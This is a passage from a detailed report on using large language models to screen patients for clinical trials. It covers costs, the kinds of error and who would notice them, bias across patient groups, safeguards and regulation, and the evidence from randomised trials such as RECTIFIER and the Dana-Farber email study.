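| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $4.66 | $2.45 |

These estimates exclude the cost of the text the model writes and any discounts for repeated or non-urgent requests. Even the highest estimate is about a third of the $13.33 assumed for a manual review. Covering several trials in one pass would lower the cost per pair. But if the software sent the whole record separately for each of 20 criteria, Claude Opus 5 would cost about $47 per patient.

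The last column reflects TRACE, a program Cahoon and colleagues developed to remove template text and all but the first copy of repeated passages. It cut the total text by 47%, and preparing the 1,000 records cost $4.47. Models extracted facts about liver transplants and childbirth about as accurately from the shortened notes as from the originals. Nobody has tested TRACE on trial eligibility, where removing copies could help or hurt accuracy. An old sentence about "current radiotherapy" would remain only in the note where a doctor first wrote it, which should help the model date it correctly. But if a doctor deliberately repeated that a patient had received no radiotherapy, TRACE would delete the later confirmation.

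Hospitals that run open models on their own computers pay no fee per request, but they have to buy and maintain the hardware. The San Antonio system runs on four graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Syed and colleagues call this setup cost-efficient but do not give its price.

### Costs outside the model bill

The largest expenses may be for staff who never appear in a cost per patient. Some of this work happens once, but much of it recurs with each trial or each change to a patient's record:

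| Work | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| Connecting records and building the software | 100 to 120 hours in a project on another disease |
| Encoding each protocol and its amendments | Weekly meetings for a month at UT Southwestern |
| Privacy safeguards | Local hardware in San Antonio, with no price given |
| Staff training | No figure in any of these studies |
| Screening patients again | $0.35 to $4.66 per full record, calculated above |
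| Contacting more candidates | No figure in any of these studies |

*Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* reports the time needed to build a system that finds patients with eosinophilic esophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet. The team spent about 40 hours obtaining the data and 60 to 80 developing the system, including 20 on refining the prompts. GPT-4 then cost $0.50 to $0.80 per record, while a clinician took 15 to 20 minutes to review one. A clinician could have reviewed 300 to 480 charts by hand in the 100 to 120 hours it took to set up this system, which had to recognise only one disease.

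A trial-screening system needs new work for every protocol. *Enhancing Oncology Trial Recruitment with AI*, by Giuliani Schmitt, Taing and colleagues, describes a later UT Southwestern project that used GPT-4o with retrieval for three cancer trials between November 2024 and February 2025. The team selected only five or six key criteria per trial. In the first month, they met weekly to examine false inclusions and exclusions and adjust the prompts, and a physician judged every patient the system had ranked. For one complex criterion, sensitivity rose from 75% to 86% and specificity from 85% to 100%. The meetings were evidently worthwhile, but they took time from the staff whose workload the system was meant to reduce.

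A protocol amendment can mean repeating much of this work. If the sponsor of Anna's trial shortened the required gap after radiotherapy from four weeks to two, someone would have to change the criterion and test the new version. The system would also have to rescreen patients it had rejected under the old rule.

Patients' eligibility changes even when the protocol does not. On 20 May, Anna was ineligible because her radiotherapy had ended only 16 days earlier. By 15 June she met all four criteria, but after 22 June her creatinine result would be more than 14 days old. A system that screened her only in May would have correctly found her ineligible but missed that she later became eligible.

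Screening one pair every week for six months would cost about $25 at MSK-MATCH's rate. If 38.1% of the results needed human review each week, staff would spend a total of seven minutes on that pair at 43 seconds per review, or more than three hours at 20 minutes per review. Software could avoid most of this cost and review time by checking only new documents and criteria with time limits. These savings matter at the scale of a hospital. Stanford had about 2.06 million patient encounters in its 2024 financial year, and sending the full record to a model at each encounter would cost between $0.7 million and $9.6 million a year at the prices above.

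Finding more candidates also creates work, since someone has to discuss each one with the doctor and contact the patient. For TRIAGE, the lower threshold would have added 47 candidates per 1,000 pairs. At an assumed half hour each, they would take 23.5 hours, which is small compared with the roughly 308 hours that MSK-MATCH's figures imply for 1,000 pairs after an audit. Formal screening costs more, but the workflow is meant to bring more patients to that stage.

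### When the savings cover the set-up

Qian's (2026) economic framework in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* treats recruitment as a chain in which the condition of the records affects the choice of model, how people check its output, and finally the costs. Qian adds the redesign of staff's work, incident reviews, audit logs and regulatory validation to the items above. A model adapted to one hospital may suit its records better but is expensive to develop and hard to transfer. A general cloud model is easier to replace but may need more checking and stricter rules on data transfer.

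Qian proposes that handling more cases makes a system more economical only if oversight and validation costs stay low enough relative to the gains. This is plausible, but Qian derives it from theory and published literature, not hospital accounts, and gives no threshold. The literature on time is also mixed. Qian cites a randomised study by Guido and colleagues as showing a substantial reduction in processing time, whereas Parikh's completed trial found none.

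The 100-case example allows a rough test of the proposition. The number of pairs a trial needs before it repays its set-up is

pairs needed = 60 × set-up hours / minutes saved per pair.

With 43-second reviews and the 10% audit, the workflow saves 18.5 minutes per pair. If reviews still take 20 minutes, it saves 11.1 minutes. A trial that needed 20 hours of set-up would recover that time after 65 pairs in the first case and 108 in the second.

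Many trials are smaller than that. The 12 pancreatic cancer trials in the French study had an average of 28 pairs each. At that size, the workflow would save about nine hours per trial at best, and about five if assisted review were no faster. A month of weekly meetings with several people could easily use up either saving. Triage therefore makes most sense for trials with many possible candidates, or for groups of trials with similar criteria that can share the same set-up. For other trials, it would be worthwhile only if it found patients whom staff would miss.

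The money saved per enrolled patient is harder to estimate. Morrison and colleagues cite a cost of $129 to $336 per enrolled patient for manual eligibility screening, but this comes from a 2012 study and cannot be compared directly with MSK-MATCH's $0.96 per screened pair. If one in 20 screened pairs led to an enrolment, MSK-MATCH would cost $19.20 per enrolled patient, excluding set-up and possibly staff time.

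Sponsors have much larger sums at stake. Qian quotes industry estimates that each day of delayed enrolment costs a sponsor between $600,000 and $8 million in lost revenue. Those estimates don't measure what AI screening saves. Any gain from faster enrolment would go to the sponsor, so a hospital that pays for the software and the coordinators would benefit only if its contract with the sponsor covered those costs.

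## Which errors remain, and who would notice them?

Staff are far more likely to discover a false inclusion than a false exclusion. A patient wrongly judged eligible talks to a doctor and, after consenting, has formal screening tests. Any of these steps can reveal the mistake. A patient wrongly judged ineligible leaves the process, and if the AI closed the case by itself, nobody opens the chart again unless an auditor happens to pick it. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) calls such a patient a recruitment loss that is "largely invisible".

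### One error of each kind

Suppose the system screens Anna on 15 June, finds only her 2021 biopsy and rejects her as HER2-negative. The old report is unambiguous, so the system closes the case and Anna does not appear on the coordinator's list. Her oncologist knows about the April result, but would notice the error only by remembering the trial and wondering why nobody had suggested her. The sponsor sees only that the trial is recruiting slowly, which could have many causes, and Anna never learns of the trial. If the hospital audits a random 10% of closed cases, there is a 90% chance that no auditor reads her chart.

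As an example of a false inclusion, suppose the other hospital gave Anna a second course of radiotherapy, which ended on 8 June, and its letter has not arrived. The system accepts her because the only letter it has gives 4 May as the end of her radiotherapy. A coordinator who reads the same record will make the same mistake. But when the doctor discusses the trial with Anna, she will probably mention treatment that ended a week ago, and if she doesn't, the study team can still ask during formal screening. The error wastes some staff time and disappoints Anna, though she could still qualify from 6 July, when four weeks will have passed, with a new creatinine test.

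Suppose, for illustration, that the coordinator catches 60% of false inclusions, the doctor catches half of the rest in conversation, and formal screening catches 90% of what remains. Then 2% of false inclusions end in enrolment (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1). If a 10% audit is the only check on exclusions, 90% of false exclusions stand. In practice the checks on false inclusions are weaker than this, because reviewers are prone to automation bias and formal screening reveals only what somebody tests or asks about. The few false inclusions that get through are serious, because the patient may receive a drug that the criteria were meant to protect them from, and inspectors would treat the enrolment as a major protocol deviation.

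The harm of a false exclusion depends on what would have happened without the AI. If nobody would have read Anna's chart, she is no worse off. She loses a chance to enroll if a coordinator used to read charts like hers and stopped because the software now screens them out.

### What causes the errors

The cause of an error largely determines who could notice it:

| Cause | Example | Who could notice |
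|---|---|---|
| Fact absent from the record | Nobody recorded Anna's performance status score | Her doctor, if someone asks |
| Outdated or contradictory notes | The system uses the 2021 biopsy and ignores the April one | A reader who opens both reports |
| Dates and order of treatment | A June note repeats a sentence from May: "finished radiotherapy last week" | A reader who compares it with the letter |
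| Negation | The system takes "no sign of spread to the brain" as evidence of spread | Anyone who reads the sentence |
| Scanned text | The software reads a creatinine of 0.9 on a fax as 9 | A reader who looks at the original image |
| Clinical judgement | A protocol excludes "significant" heart disease, and the notes describe a mild valve problem | A doctor |

Source links make mistakes with negation and scanned text easier to spot, but are little help with an outdated result.

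The 12-month evaluation of Massive Bio's system, with 3,804 cancer patients, also counted errors by cause. The system is neuro-symbolic, which means that language models extract facts from the documents and explicit rules then decide eligibility. The rules belong to a knowledge graph, a map of medical concepts and the relations between them. Two oncologists provided the reference standard. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026) reports a sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each. At those rates the system gets 160 of every 1,000 patient-trial pairs wrong, whatever share of them is eligible. If the breakdown covers all of these errors, it works out like this:

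| Cause | Share of errors | Errors per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and order of events | 32% | 51 |
| Missing coded data | 28% | 45 |
| Ambiguous wording and negation | 18% | 29 |
| Misread scans and faxes | 12% | 19 |
| Terms linked to the wrong medical concept | 10% | 16 |

Date errors were the most common, even though explicit rules can calculate intervals exactly. A rule that counts 28 days needs a starting date, and a note may give only "early spring" or contradict another note. The knowledge graph therefore removed fewer errors than might be expected from its purpose. Without it, the system's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.79.

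Missing data often caused false exclusions when the notes implied that a patient met a criterion but nobody had recorded it explicitly, as with Anna's performance status. But the share of errors due to missing information varies a lot between systems. It was more than half in VERDICT's test on short synthetic descriptions.

The breakdown has no category for clinical judgement, and it doesn't show how many errors of each kind were false exclusions. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. An F1 score of 0.82 with 84% sensitivity and specificity implies that about 43% of pairs were eligible, but oncologists confirmed 17,912 of the 23,912 pairs screened, or 75%. The accuracy figures probably come from a different set of pairs. The study was not independent either. In an abstract on the same evaluation, *Transforming oncology clinical trial matching through multi-agent AI*, Loaiza-Bonilla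 discloses a leadership role at Massive Bio.

A mistake in interpreting the protocol can affect every patient in the trial. Stanford's *Failure Case Analysis* describes such errors in SATIR, including a misread criterion, a missing link between two medical concepts and a numerical limit that is off by one. Correcting the cause fixes all the cases it affected, but until then the system may keep rejecting suitable patients for the same wrong reason. Staff can look for this without reading charts by counting how often each criterion leads to a rejection. If one criterion suddenly accounts for most of a trial's rejections, someone should compare the system's version with the protocol.

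### Three cases where clinicians kept a trial open

Criteria that need clinical judgement caused trouble for TrialGPT 2.0 at a tumour board at the University of Illinois. Fang and colleagues had clinicians and the system search for trials separately for 27 patients between February and July 2026. For three patients, all the trials that the board finally recommended came from the clinicians' search alone. Fang and colleagues found that TrialGPT 2.0 had applied the criteria literally each time:

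- It rejected the patient with a lung tumour, described earlier, whose chemotherapy had followed a misdiagnosis.
- It rejected a patient for a trial that closely matched the tumour's biomarkers. The protocol required the cancer to have progressed on a particular drug, with no other treatment since, and the patient had received another treatment in between.
- It ranked biologically relevant trials low for a patient with a poor performance status and severe other illnesses, including advanced dementia.

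Only the lung tumour case looks like a clear error about eligibility. The patient with the extra treatment did fail the criterion as written, and the trial team could not simply make an exception. Under the European Medicines Agency's edition of the international standard for running trials, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), departures from the protocol generally need an ethics committee's prior approval. The clinicians considered the trial worth discussing, which they could do without finding the patient eligible. A sponsor might, for example, be planning to amend the criterion.

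The team noticed these cases because clinicians had searched for trials themselves. They also checked all 339 trials that TrialGPT 2.0 proposed and found 12 for which the patient was ineligible. Nobody did the same check on the trials it had ranked low, so TrialGPT 2.0 may have missed other suitable trials that the clinicians' search also missed.

Literal matching is a wider problem. Morrison and colleagues note that requiring a match on every criterion often excludes patients who may still be eligible. They cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which giving more weight to important criteria improved matching. A triage system could apply this finding cautiously by sending a patient to a doctor when the only failed criterion concerns the reason for an earlier treatment or its place in the treatment sequence.

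### Differences between groups of patients

Few studies have measured whether AI screening works equally well for different groups of patients. In Massive Bio's study, the largest difference in F1 score was about seven percentage points, between white patients and Black or African American patients. This was below the researchers' preset limit of ten points. They attributed the difference mainly to fragmented care histories and missing coded data rather than model bias.

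If that explanation is right, the remedy is better records, but the effect on patients is the same. Suppose a required treatment date is missing for 10 of 100 eligible patients in one group and 30 of 100 in another, whose members have been treated at several hospitals. A system that counts missing information as a failed criterion rejects three times as many eligible patients in the second group, although it applies the same rule to everyone. Sending these cases to a coordinator avoids the rejections, but more patients in the second group then have to wait.

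*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* tests nine language models for their own bias by keeping the medical facts constant. The researchers wrote 15 patient descriptions for each of 58 trial protocols. They made 34 versions of each description, one without any social details and 33 that added a label such as race, gender, sexual orientation, unemployment or homelessness. The models scored eligibility from 1 to 5. Most labels changed the score by no more than 0.05 points. Homelessness lowered it by 0.12, the only change larger than the 0.10 points that the researchers considered trivial.

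The effects were larger when the models judged matters outside the criteria. Homelessness lowered a patient's score for likely adherence to the trial by about 0.6 points and for resources by about 0.7. Prompts should therefore ask whether a patient meets each criterion, not whether the patient is a good candidate overall. Armitage's account of prescreening shows that human staff make such judgements too, so removing the AI would not remove the problem. The experiment cannot detect unequal documentation because every version of a patient contained the same medical facts.

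Developers can try to reduce such gaps when training a model. Yin and colleagues describe FairPM, a matching model that takes race and gender into account to do this. It greatly reduced differences between groups in the share of patients accepted and the share of eligible patients found, but was slightly less accurate. The share of eligible patients found is the better target for trial screening, since groups can differ in the proportion of their members who are eligible.

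There is little evidence on other characteristics. CancerNetwork gives no separate results for sex or age, and the labelling experiment varied gender but not age. Wójcik and colleagues point out that developers have built and tested these systems mainly on English-language records from a small number of centres. The PANCR-AI study used French reports but had no English ones for comparison. None of these studies compares accuracy on short and long records.

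A single hospital would struggle to fill these gaps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity between 84% and 77%, it would need about

7.84 × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.07² ≈ 498

eligible pairs in each group. The San Antonio test had 11 in total. Hospitals that use the same system would have to pool their results.

### Matching safeguards to errors

No single safeguard covers all these errors, but each of the main ones has a fairly obvious counterpart:

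| Error | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The system rejects a patient on an outdated fact | A person checks the deciding fact before the case closes |
| A correct rejection becomes wrong later | The system screens the patient again when a new note arrives or a waiting period ends |
| A model update introduces new mistakes | The hospital records the version behind every verdict and tests the new one |
| The system misreads local abbreviations or a new protocol | Staff test it on the hospital's own records first |
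| Someone finds a mistake and nobody corrects it | A named person has the authority to suspend the system |

If reviewing every rejection takes too long, a hospital could focus on patients whom the system rejects on a single criterion. A patient rejected on three unrelated criteria is eligible only if all three labels are wrong. Anna was rejected on HER2 alone, so a coordinator would see her case and could look for a later biopsy. This works only if the system assesses every criterion instead of stopping at the first failure.

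Screening a patient again corrects an old verdict only if the software also searches the record again. If it just adds each new note to the facts it extracted before, it will keep Anna's 2021 result until another document mentions HER2. If the hospital records which software version screened each patient, it can find and rescreen everyone a faulty version rejected, not only the patient whose case revealed the fault.

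Wójcik and colleagues propose a framework for introducing AI at trial sites in stages. At first, the AI's verdicts are not allowed to influence any trial decision. The hospital then runs the AI alongside its existing process in a supervised pilot, and a person reviews every eligibility verdict. The hospital and sponsor agree on acceptable error levels before testing begins. The AI enters routine use only if it meets them in the pilot and again on new patients. It returns to pilot conditions if its performance drops or someone changes the model without retesting it.

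The framework requires a person to review every eligibility verdict, even in routine use. MSK-MATCH would not meet this standard because it closed most cases automatically. Wójcik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves screening, so its review requirement is a reason for caution but not evidence that triage fails.

The framework is also stricter about including ineligible patients than about missing eligible ones, even though later checks usually catch the first error. It allows no ineligible patients in the screening log, the trial's list of candidates, but sets no limit on missed patients. The hospital only has to report sensitivity and compare it with that of its current process. The limit of zero can apply only to facts already in the record, since formal screening may reveal others. Hospitals that adopt the framework should add a limit on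 missed patients.

Wójcik and colleagues expect the hospital to test the system and watch for declining performance, the sponsor to approve its continued use, and the vendor to announce every update. But most trial contracts do not pay for testing and monitoring, and staff are unlikely to do work that nobody has funded or assigned. This is a particular problem for small hospitals, which may have to use a system the sponsor chose and whose updates they don't control.

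Some errors happen outside any approved system. A coordinator may paste part of a chart into a public chatbot and copy its summary into a screening note. If the summary omits an exclusion criterion, the hospital cannot later find out which model produced it or what text the coordinator entered. Wójcik and colleagues suggest this may currently be the most common failure, though they give no figures. They recommend a clear policy and an approved tool for the same tasks, so that staff have less reason to break the rules.

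### What is required and what is recommended

No regulator's text described here requires a person to review each rejection during prescreening. The main obligations come from good clinical practice, the international standard in the EMA document, which becomes binding where national law adopts it, and from data-protection law:

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| The investigator remains responsible for eligibility decisions | Required by good clinical practice |
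| Software is fit for purpose, with testing in proportion to the risk | Required by good clinical practice |
| The hospital assesses the risks to patients' data | In practice required in the EU |
| A person reviews every verdict on eligibility | Recommended by Wójcik and colleagues |
| Developers and hospitals test for differences between groups after launch | Recommended |
| The system screens rejected patients again | Not addressed directly |

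Under good clinical practice, an investigator may delegate tasks but keeps overall responsibility for them. Wójcik and colleagues infer that an AI system is a tool used by a person with delegated duties, so responsibility cannot pass to the software or its vendor. *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*, a summary of the standard, adds that the parties must document who is responsible for each computer system and keep the records of its testing. The standard also calls for an audit trail, which Global Health Training Centre's *ICH GCP R3 Glossary* defines as records that allow someone to reconstruct events, including automated actions. An automatic rejection should therefore be recorded, even if nobody is required to review the record.

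The standard also warns against unnecessarily excluding particular groups of people, but this principle concerns trial design and does not set a minimum accuracy for finding eligible patients in each group. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends testing for differences in this accuracy between groups. It lists a fairness test for patient-trial matching among the checks for developers and hospitals after a system is in use.

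Wójcik and colleagues conclude that the EU's AI Act covers commercial language models used for prescreening but usually does not class them as high-risk. The remaining duties are mainly to make sure that staff understand AI and to tell people when they are interacting with it. EU data-protection law may require more, because it restricts decisions made by software alone when they significantly affect a person. If the system closes Anna's case and no human ever sees it, software alone has made the decision. No court has yet ruled on whether losing the chance to join a trial is a significant enough effect.

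The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published draft guidance on the credibility of AI models. According to Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*, the guidance covers only models that support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so ordinary prescreening appears to fall outside it. *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), written jointly by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA, recommends testing the complete system, including how people interact with the AI, and re-evaluating it at regular intervals. These principles are not formal guidance, according to the law firm McGuireWoods in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*.

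The FDA has also proposed a pilot programme on AI in early-phase trials. In *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), the agency names recruitment as a possible focus and asks the public how to assess fairness across groups of patients. The request creates no obligations. Al-Faruque's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (2026) reported in July that companies and academics wanted the agency to explain the programme's aims and set up a governance structure for it.

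## Does AI-assisted screening bring more patients into trials?

The best evidence comes from two randomised trials in Boston. AI-assisted screening nearly doubled the number of patients who entered a heart failure trial at the hospital group Mass General Brigham. At the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, AI-triggered emails about matching cancer trials made no detectable difference. The two AIs did different jobs, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

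### Faster screening for a heart failure trial

Unlu and colleagues (JAMA, 2025) tested RECTIFIER on live recruitment after it had done about as well as study staff on past records. The patients were candidates for COPILOT-HF, a trial of a programme to get people with heart failure onto the best available treatment.

A database query first identified possible candidates. According to the registry record reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, they needed a heart failure diagnosis, a recent measurement of how well the heart pumps, and a visit to the hospital group in the past two years. The trial then randomly assigned 4,476 patients to screening by either staff or RECTIFIER.

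Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes how each group was screened. In the manual group, staff read the charts. In the AI group, RECTIFIER checked notes and other records for symptoms, chronic diseases, medicines and other criteria, and staff then did a short final review of the charts it had marked eligible. The account mentions no review of the patients RECTIFIER rejected, so those rejections seem to have been final. Patient navigators, who did not know which group a patient belonged to, phoned everyone found eligible.

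HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives the percentages in the first two rows of this table:

| Result | AI-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Judged eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those judged eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The AI group had 16 more enrolments than the manual group, mostly because there were more people to call. If the 458 patients in the AI group had enrolled at the manual group's rate of 6.7%, there would have been about 31 enrolments, which accounts for 12 of the extra 16. Chance could easily explain the other four. The similar enrolment rates also suggest that RECTIFIER did not lengthen the list by adding unsuitable patients.

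More patients were probably found eligible in the AI group because screening was faster. Random assignment should have put about the same proportion of eligible patients in each group, and screening lasted for a set period. The main outcome was the time it took to find a patient eligible, and at any given moment the rate in the AI group was 1.78 times that in the other group. Accuracy is a less likely explanation because, in the 2024 comparison, staff found nearly as many of the eligible patients as RECTIFIER did and wrongly accepted more of the ineligible ones. With enough time, they should have produced a list at least as long. The number of charts each group finished would settle the question, but Mass General Brigham does not report it.

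If speed was the main advantage, the benefit depends on a backlog. Unlu says AI could almost halve the time a trial needs to complete enrolment. That is plausible when thousands of charts are unread, as they were here, but a coordinator who already reads every new chart within a day or two has little to gain. Delay also matters more in some trials than in others. Heart failure is a long-term condition, so a patient whose chart goes unread for two months will often still qualify. Anna's creatinine result is valid for only 14 days, so reading her chart late could have the same effect as not reading it.

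The result is encouraging, but it rests on only 54 enrolments. A simple calculation from the published counts puts the AI group's enrolment rate at between 1.05 and 3.2 times the manual group's. With two fewer enrolments in the AI group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The study covered one protocol at one hospital group, whose researchers built the tool. Three of them, including Unlu, hold shares in a company called AIwithCare. The researchers found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between the patients enrolled through the two methods, but with so few enrolments they could have detected only very large ones.

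### Emails to oncologists at Dana-Farber

The Dana-Farber trial was much larger. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025) followed 20,707 adults with solid tumours whose DNA the hospital had sequenced, assigning two thirds to the intervention and one third to a control group.

Each day, the AI in this study read each new imaging report and estimated the probability that it described a growing or spreading cancer and the probability that the patient would start a new drug treatment within 30 days. Doctors usually need information about trials at such moments. The AI did not check patients against a trial's full criteria. MatchMiner, an older program, found matching trials by comparing the mutations in a tumour with those that trials target. When both probabilities passed their thresholds within a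 week, the patient's doctor received an email listing the matching trials, 48 to 72 hours after the scan.

Over 17 months, the system sent 2,136 emails to 151 doctors about 1,102 patients. The enrolment rates were almost the same:

| Patients | Enrolled, intervention | Enrolled, control | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,707 | 2.20% | 2.03% | 0.18 points (−0.25 to 0.58) |
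| 2,127 whom the AI ever flagged | 18.05% | 18.50% | −0.45 points (−4.01 to 3.02) |
| 2,036 who started a new drug treatment | 22.67% | 20.14% | 2.53 points (−1.25 to 6.21) |

The result for all patients is weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests. Emails were sent about only around 8% of the intervention group, so even a rise of five percentage points in those patients' enrolment would have raised the overall rate by only 0.4 points. The result for flagged patients is a better test. Its confidence interval makes a gain of more than about three points unlikely, which is roughly a sixth of the 18.5% base rate. An effect as large as RECTIFIER's would have been clearly detectable.

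The one hint of a benefit was among patients who started a new treatment, of whom 27.5% in the intervention group consented to a trial, compared with 23.3% in the control group (*P* = 0.04). But Mazor and colleagues tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result just below the significance threshold would be unsurprising even if the intervention had no effect.

Poor timing may have contributed. At the threshold for predicting a new treatment, the AI flagged 52% of the scans that were followed by one, and 35% of its positive predictions were correct. Feedback from doctors was more favorable. In 83% of their responses, they agreed that the patient was likely to change treatment soon or had already done so, but they responded to only 12% of the emails.

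Mazor and colleagues also tested whether human checking would help. For half of the intervention group, a research assistant read the patient's record before each email was sent and withheld the email if the patient had a common reason for exclusion. The assistant withheld 269 of 1,158 emails, mainly because of uncontrolled brain tumours (96) and disease that doctors could not measure on a scan (76). A system that read the notes against full criteria might have caught both. Enrolment was no higher in this half, which isn't very surprising, because removing unsuitable patients from a list does not add suitable ones. Checking could have raised enrolment only by making doctors take the remaining emails more seriously.

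### Where each AI entered the workflow

The two interventions differ at nearly every step:

| | RECTIFIER | Dana-Farber |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI read | Clinical notes and other records | Imaging reports |
| What it estimated | Whether the patient met one trial's criteria | Whether the cancer had progressed and treatment would soon change |
| What it replaced | Most of the staff's chart reading | Nothing; it added an email |
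| Who received the result | Study staff | The patient's own doctor |
| Who approached the patient | A navigator assigned to call | The doctor, if the doctor chose to |

RECTIFIER sped up screening that staff already had to do, and someone was waiting for the results. At Dana-Farber, by contrast, the email went to a busy doctor who had not asked for it and who still had to consider the trials, discuss one with the patient and arrange a referral.

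The doctors may also have learned little from the emails. Mazor and colleagues think many of them already knew the trials in their own specialty. In support of this, 18.5% of flagged patients in the control group enrolled without any email. The researchers suggest that notices might do more in community hospitals, where doctors are less likely to know which trials are open, especially if the matching used more than tumour mutations and progression.

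We can't tell from these trials how much each difference mattered. An informative experiment would use one AI on one set of patients and randomly send the matches to either the treating doctor or a coordinator with time to follow them up.

### Recommendations at a tumour board

TrialGPT 2.0 did find trials that specialists had missed. At the University of Illinois tumour board described earlier, the board reviewed the clinicians' and the AI's lists for the 27 patients and made 54 recommendations, as Fang and colleagues report:

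| Who found the trial | Final recommendations |
|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0 alone | 37 |
| Both | 8 |
| Clinicians alone | 9 |

The clinicians' own search led to a trial recommendation for 11 patients. Adding TrialGPT 2.0's suggestions raised the number to 21. The other six patients had no recommendation from either source.

This is good evidence that the clinicians' search missed useful trials, but it's less clear that the AI searched better. TrialGPT 2.0 proposed 339 trials, or more than 12 per patient, and the board recommended 45 of them. The board judged that patients might be able to enter another 282, but that these were not a priority, for example because standard treatment was preferable or the evidence for the biomarker was weak. A long list naturally yields more recommendations, but it also takes more work to review. Clinicians who knew that an AI was searching the same registry might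 also have searched less thoroughly than usual, though Fang and colleagues report no sign of this.

Before a recommended patient can enrol, the trial must have a free place, the doctor has to discuss it with the patient, and the patient has to consent and pass formal screening. Fang and colleagues did not measure any of these steps. The 54 recommendations went to only 21 people, who would usually join one treatment trial at a time, so the ten patients who had no recommendation before matter most for enrolment.

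At Dana-Farber's enrolment rates, those ten extra patients with a recommendation would mean roughly one or two more enrolments. In a pilot before the randomised trial, staff contacted the oncologists of 74 patients about specific trials, and five of the patients (7%) enrolled. In the randomised trial, about 18% of flagged patients entered some trial.

### Do logistics and consent now matter more than matching?

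Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), in *From matching to facilitation*, argue that AI matching is already accurate enough and that the main obstacles come later. They run an AI unit and recruit patients at a cancer centre in Jerusalem with more than 120 open trials. They describe enrolment as a funnel in which some patients drop out at each stage. Matching affects only the first stage, identifying the patient. Someone then has to raise the trial during a visit, obtain consent and arrange the practical details.

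Yaacov and colleagues' most concrete example is time, since a consent discussion typically takes 60 to 90 minutes but a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. Patients may also face extra blood tests, scans and travel, or prefer a standard treatment to being assigned one at random. Yaacov and colleagues want AI to help with these later steps. It could show trials next to standard treatments while the doctor is choosing, check appointments and travel before the doctor mentions a trial, write readable summaries for patients, and record why people decline.

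Charles Jiang, an oncologist at UT Southwestern, describes the same problem from the doctor's side in *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem* (2026), an article for ASCO AI in Oncology. A doctor who receives a match still has to find out which biopsies the trial requires, how long the patient must go without other treatment and whom to call. In community practice nobody pays for this work, while doctors' pay depends on how many patients they see. Jiang estimates that matching gets about 20% of the way to solving the problem, but gives no data to support this.

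Yaacov and colleagues rely mainly on the Dana-Farber trial, which is weaker evidence than they suggest. Its AI predicted when treatment would change, and the matching relied on tumour mutations, so the trial was not the test of near-expert AI matching that they present it as. It found that emailing specialists did not raise enrolment, but did not test whether a full check of the notes would.

In the RECTIFIER trial, enrolment was higher with AI-assisted screening, although both groups had the same navigators and consent process. Finding eligible patients therefore limited enrolment in that trial, which counts against the claim that matching no longer matters much. Yaacov and colleagues do not discuss this comparison.

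But the same trial also supports part of their argument, because 423 of the 458 patients judged eligible in the AI group had not enrolled when the study ended. Some may have declined, and others may not have answered the phone. A breast cancer programme at Yale, which had no control group, enrolled a larger share of eligible patients, though still a minority. Coordinators there confirmed 263 of the AI's candidates for one trial and 140 for another, and about 14% and 22% of them, respectively, enrolled.

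Both positions fit a simple formula:

enrolments = eligible patients × share found × share of those found who enrol.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 eligible patients, finds half of them and enrols 8% of those it finds, for a total of 40. It would enrol 72 if it found 90% of eligible patients, or if it still found half but enrolled 14.4% of them. Once it finds 90%, finding the rest would add only eight patients, while doubling the enrolment rate to 16% would add 72.

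The argument for working on logistics is therefore strongest where staff already know about most eligible patients, as the specialists at Dana-Farber may have. Where thousands of charts are waiting, faster screening can still bring in more people. Refusal may also explain fewer of the later losses than it seems to. By Kern's figures, most cancer patients agree when staff invite them, although doctors had probably chosen those patients partly because a trial seemed manageable for them. If most patients elsewhere would also agree, many of the losses happen between the match and the invitation, the stage Jiang describes.

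### The MSK-MATCH study and other tests under way

Neither randomised trial tested the kind of triage MSK-MATCH uses, but the system's developers have designed a study to do so. Each participating doctor in the breast radiation oncology service at Memorial Sloan Kettering alternates monthly between the AI-assisted workflow and usual care.

In the AI months, MSK-MATCH screens every new patient before the first visit. A coordinator checks the cases it sends for review, and each doctor receives one summary report before the week's clinic. This timing is closer to what Yaacov and colleagues recommend than an email after a scan, because the report arrives just before the doctor and patient discuss treatment. The main outcome is the share of patients who join one of the service's treatment trials within 60 days of their first visit. The team will also compare the number of patient-trial pairs screened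 and the cost per pair.

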